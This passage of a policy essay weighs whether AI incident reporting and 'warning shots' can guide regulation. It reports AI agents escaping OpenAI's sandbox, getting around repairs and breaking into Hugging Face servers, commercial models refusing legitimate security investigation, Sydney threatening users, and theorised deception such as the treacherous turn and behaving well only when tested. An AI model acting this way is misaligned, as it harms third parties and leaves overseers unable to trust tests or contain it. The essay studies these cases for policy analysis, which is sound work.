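Industry groups object most often to the cost of following different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to work out the cost of reporting an incident.

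Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This is a reasonable objection to many state laws, but a weak one to the frontier laws, which apply only to companies that train models with enormous amounts of computing power.

The cost argument is stronger when it is about the people who have to read the reports. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single test. If one agent in 100 tried something forbidden and the law treated every attempt as a near miss, the test would produce hundreds of reports, nearly all of them about agents that ran into a barrier and gave up. Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear regulators had the same difficulty picking out the reports that mattered. Companies could report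 the number of minor attempts each month and describe only the serious ones in full. Regulators could then track the rate without reading every transcript.

The legal risk of describing a failure candidly is harder to reduce. Under both investigation bills, the board's reviews would not assign liability, and the FRONTIER Act keeps incident reports confidential. The underlying facts can still come out despite these protections, and they should, because a victim needs some way to learn who caused the harm. Aviation law keeps the NTSB's report out of damages suits, but lawyers can still look for their own evidence.

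A confidential report can also leave victims worse off if it replaces a public one. Two of the first three organisations that Anthropic could contact had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had been able to meet its legal duty by reporting confidentially to a government office, those two might never have found out.

Some AI incidents can't be traced to a single cause in one system. At Hugging Face, the impossible tasks, the gaps in the network controls and the agents' message board all contributed. An investigator who studied any one agent's transcript could miss the board's influence on the group. One company held all the records in that case, but if a shopping agent from one developer persuaded a banking agent from another to make a fraudulent payment, each company would have only half of the conversation, and both might miss the incident.

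The existing laws require the developer of a particular model to report incidents, which works when only one developer is involved. In the banking example, the bank would probably notice first, when a customer complained. The frontier laws do not require the bank to report, and the two developers would not know they had anything to report until the bank told them.

Sidhu and colleagues describe one way to analyse such cases, which comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan. The method separates three kinds of contributing factor: how developers built and trained the agent, the circumstances it was working in, and mistakes in its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the development factors would include training that had rewarded agents for probing forbidden areas. The circumstances would include the impossible tasks and the message board, and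 the reasoning mistakes would include the agents' false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

To use the method, investigators need logs of what each agent did, what information it received and which tools it could use. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of today's agents may not keep enough of this to trace an incident. Crash investigators have flight recordings because regulators required aircraft to carry recorders in advance. A reporting law for AI agents may need a similar rule about which records to keep and for how long. In August, Anthropic was able to find a break-in from January only because it still had the transcripts.

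## Whether the worst AI harms would leave a usable warning

AI companies could learn from the 2026 break-ins because the damage was limited, the transcripts survived and there was time to make changes. Some critics doubt, for several independent reasons, that the most serious AI harms would leave the same chance to learn.

### Losses that allow no second attempt

People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this can't work for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because nobody could apply the lesson afterwards.

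People might still learn from smaller accidents first, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. If they are right, a series of small accidents is little help in predicting the size of the next one.

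Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and work out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it.

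Regulators can often act on an incident without understanding its mechanism. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects decades before anyone knew how it caused them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could change its tests, network controls and training without locating the tendency to attack inside the model. Not knowing the mechanism matters more for the next model. NASA could tell which of its fixes would still work in a redesigned spacecraft, while an AI developer has to test each new model and hope the tests cover whatever is new.

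Some smaller losses are also irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, even if someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later.

### Systems that might hide harmful aims

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described what he called a treacherous turn. An AI with aims its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It acts on those aims only once it expects to succeed.

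Bostrom's example directly challenges learning from incidents. He imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, investigators blame the software's poor judgement, and smarter software has fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. This is true of every system they have seen, but it could be false of a system smart enough to behave safely until it has a chance to do harm.

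A toy calculation shows how concealment makes testing less informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has harmful aims, and that such a system would give itself away in 1% of tests. It would pass 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time, while a harmless system always would. After 100 clean tests, the regulator should put the chance of harmful aims at:

(0.10 × 0.37) / (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4%

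If the harmful system can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, the 0.37 becomes 1 and the answer stays at 10%, whether there are 100 tests or a million.

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 mostly did not hide what they were doing. They wrote out their plans and doubts, which is good evidence that those models do not reliably conceal their intentions. It is weaker evidence that no model does, because investigators can find only the misbehaviour that a model failed to hide. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly decided that its target was fake, but a system that behaved well only in tests would also need to judge whether its situation was real.

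### Warnings that look like minor bugs

An AI system may misbehave openly and still not alarm anyone. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users but had no way to carry out the threats. People made jokes and songs about the threats while Microsoft patched the behaviour.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, uses Sydney to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a small bug that the company has already fixed. A promise to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

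Early attempts at deception will also look clumsy, because weak systems will make them. Gwern compares them to a small child's cold threat to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow out of it, but nobody has comparable experience with AI. People also get used to near misses, so anyone who lists the times the Cold War almost turned nuclear can expect to be told that it never did.

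People disagreed about the Hugging Face intrusion, as Gwern would expect. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison linked to a commentary on whether this was the first known runaway AI agent "or a very bad marketing stunt" (Willison, 2026). *AI Radar #35*, from the newsletter Against Moloch, called the intrusion the first warning shot and a clear demonstration of what happens when alignment falls behind capabilities. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argued that it had exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. Toner runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

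The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a civilisation engaged in a conspiracy. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) answered that treating software as if it had human motives distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI, and that the real danger was inadequate safeguards. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, takes a position between the two, attributing the incident to a whole agent system that included tools, permissions and monitoring as well as a model.

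These readings lead to different remedies. If weak safeguards were the main cause, better sandboxes and monitoring should prevent most repeats. If the models' training was the main cause, a stronger sandbox might hold only until a more capable model found a way out. OpenAI changed both the safeguards and the training, so it did not have to decide which mattered more, but a legislator drafting a narrow rule might have to.

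Gwern's argument fits what happened inside OpenAI before the intrusion better than it fits the reaction afterwards. OpenAI staff had treated the agents' behaviour as a software fault to patch. After the intrusion, both developers paused some of their work and politicians proposed new rules, though no federal bill had become law by the end of November. The reaction was probably stronger because the agents had got into a real company's servers, so nobody could say that it had happened only in a laboratory.

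### Disasters that teach the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any AI disaster that people survive to come from a system much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, which they think would not make a clumsy first attempt. People could then learn correct lessons about the weaker system that do not help with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the danger came from the wrong people having AI, and that the world urgently needs a better model for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Either response would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

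Covid-19 has been cited as a real case of a missed lesson. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Scientists still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic, but the possibility alone might have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unrestricted worldwide.

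A shock can also produce a strong response against something other than its cause. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who wants a warning to lead to limits on superintelligence has to persuade officials and prepare proposals beforehand.

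One response to the Hugging Face intrusion looks a little like their bioweapon example. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 40 companies and other organisations. They pledged to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to investigate the attack and had to use a Chinese one instead.

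After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an industry alliance responded by promoting more widely available AI. The alliance was addressing a real problem, because Hugging Face had needed a model that would help it. Better defensive tools might limit the damage from the next attack without changing why agents attack.

### The reply from Narayanan and Kapoor

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to unproven systems. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks. On this view, ordinary adoption works as a long series of tests, and a system that follows orders with dangerous literalness would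 fail early in the series.

A system that was only pretending to behave would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models already show some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. In their view, developers have an advantage over a deceptive model because they can inspect its internals, and they can also use other AI systems to look for deception. If that fails, defences outside the model still make it harder for the model to cause harm.

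Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could show that it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

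A speculative risk, by this definition, can still be large, and governments had good reason to track YR4. The important question is whether the uncertainty will end in time to prevent harm. Astronomers could measure the asteroid years before any impact, but if an AI system could hide its aims, the decisive observation might come only when it acted.

Because they expect this disagreement to last, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which limits damage whatever causes it. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them whether a criminal, a careless employee or a rogue AI agent deleted the originals. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should also appeal to people who fear superintelligence, but others would not. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing model weights openly so that defenders everywhere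 can use them, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The events of 2026 support parts of this reply. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, the company replaced stolen login details, and the damage stayed limited. The commercial models refused to help the company investigate, which also fits the 2025 essay's warning that models trained to refuse security work would leave defenders worse off.

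Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument held up less well. They expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so they caused harm before being deployed. OpenAI also did not react like the robot's owner. It shut down the hacking test 55 days after agents first reached the internet without permission. Resilience also depends on who is attacked, since some of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed.

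This evidence shows that a developer can't assume a system is harmless before anyone puts it to work, but it doesn't show how a far more capable system would behave.

### Rules that arrive after the models have changed

Even a clear warning about a survivable harm may be of little use if the resulting rule comes too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's rules for AI used in hiring will apply from December 2027, six years and eight months later. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and its successor, GPT-5, 15 months later. At that rate, a company would release five new models between the Act's proposal and the date its hiring rules apply.

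Legislators can move faster. California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect about a year after it was introduced. But most of the quick laws described earlier started from an existing draft, and there won't be one for a danger that first appears in a new model.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that how quickly AI is adopted matters more than how quickly new models appear. Hospitals and banks take years to change how they work, which gives regulators time. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had not seen rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they suggest tracking adoption to see whether this changes. The argument is reasonable for hospital software, but it does not cover harm during testing, or products such as ChatGPT that reached hundreds of millions of people without any institution having to adopt them.

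How long a lesson lasts depends on what it is about:

- **A particular flaw.** This lesson can expire almost at once. OpenAI's agents got around its sandbox repairs of early July 2026 within days.
- **A model's behaviour.** Developers have to check this again in each new model. A company that has fixed its chatbot's answers in long conversations about suicide can't assume that the next version will keep the improvement.
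- **How people run tests and respond to alarms.** This carries over best. Keeping transcripts, passing alarms between teams and checking that a sandbox is really offline will help with the next model too.

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 lasted because they required companies to test each new drug, whatever was in it. AI laws can take the same approach, but some of their details will become outdated. If developers learn to achieve the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, a model as dangerous as today's could fall below SB 53's threshold. Monitoring a model's written reasoning will also stop working if future models reason in ways that their writing does not reveal.

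### How likely a loss has to be before waiting is worse

A simple calculation shows what someone has to believe in order to prefer early rules. Let C be the cost of early rules, including useful products that they delay or prevent. Let L be the cost of an unrecoverable loss, and p the amount by which early rules would reduce its probability. On average, waiting costs p × L, so waiting is worse when:

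p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose, using invented figures, that early rules would cost $100 billion and the loss would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Then C/L is 0.1%. The rules are worth having if they would cut the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.8%, because p is then 0.2%. They are not worth having if they would cut it only to 0.95%, which makes p 0.05%, even though the chance of the loss without them is still 1%.

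If the harm were recoverable and would cost $1 billion before regulators fixed the cause, preventing it with rules that cost $100 billion would not be worthwhile, even if the harm were certain. This is why waiting for incidents makes sense for many ordinary products.

The calculation so far assumes that people learn nothing by waiting. If another year of experience would allow equally effective rules that cost $60 billion, acting now costs only $40 billion more. The relevant p is then the avoidable chance of the loss during that year alone.

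Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for estimating p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example above, someone who puts p at 0.01% should wait and someone who puts it at 1% should act, and the formula gives no way to tell which estimate is right.

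It is also uncertain whether restrictions would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely, because so many products would share the same weaknesses. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, whatever the calculated benefit.

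These are strong objections to treating the result as a measurement. But a government that waits is still acting as if p were below C/L, even if it never estimates p. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. Many of these policies have a very low C. A measure costing $50 million would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of the $100 trillion loss by at least one in two million. Reporting duties and research may be that cheap, though they reduce the danger only if someone acts on what they reveal.

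### Testing and staged release

Regulators who don't want to wait for real incidents can try to get the same information more safely, most obviously through tests, but tests cover only what the tester thinks of. Microsoft's developers evidently did not expect conversations with the Bing chatbot, Sydney, to last more than a few turns, and its threats appeared in longer ones.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A more capable model could therefore get a better safety score on such a test without being safer.

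In a paper with co-authors, Kapoor and Narayanan propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center (2026)). Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks, but one always fails at the same kind of task and the other fails unpredictably. Only the first agent's owner can prevent the failures by keeping that kind of task away from it. Measuring reliability would make the early stages of adoption more informative, but a system that behaved well only while the stakes were low would also look reliable.

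In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small group before everyone else. As with the delivery robots, a small first stage will probably miss a rare harm that a larger one would reveal. If the stages are large enough, staged release works well for harms that affect users one at a time, such as bad medical advice. It offers much less protection against an agent that breaks out of its limits, because a single copy may be enough to cause the harm. The agent may also break out before the first stage begins, as OpenAI's agents did.

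### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments can also require companies to produce evidence. This is part of a wider argument about how much evidence should come before regulation. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues argued the same year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

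Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Sydney. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many work for or receive money from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The ties are relevant to how much readers trust the authors, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

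They also complain that past experience is a poor guide to unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a particular use. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt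 process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

By one count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of 15 process measures and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety. Only the EU then required incident reporting, though California has since added its own requirement.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Both would demand more evidence for more restrictive rules. Bommasani and colleagues also supported incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a particular role, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "evidence-seeking policies". The two sides mainly disagree about whether calls for evidence delay even modest rules. Casper and colleagues think such calls often do, and cite the tobacco industry, whose defenders were still asking for more proof in 1965.

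Newsom's record partly supports each side. After the 2026 break-ins he returned to ideas from the bill he had vetoed, so new evidence did change his position. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins, but companies disclosed them voluntarily, not under the reporting requirement he had signed in the meantime.

Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues say that their proposals would burden companies far less than substantive rules, and that large developers have already promised to do much of the work. This is less reassuring for smaller companies that have made no such promise. Another objection is that the required documents could lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence serves its purpose if it persuades a democracy to regulate more.

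That answer is weaker for documents that depend on candour, since the risk of lawsuits already discourages companies from putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues want to overcome this by making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's records with another's. Companies would then have to write something, but their lawyers would have strong reason to keep it bland. NASA gets candid reports from pilots by promising confidentiality instead. A government that wants both compulsory records and confidential reports would need a separate channel for each, and would have to decide which one covers an engineer's first email raising a concern.
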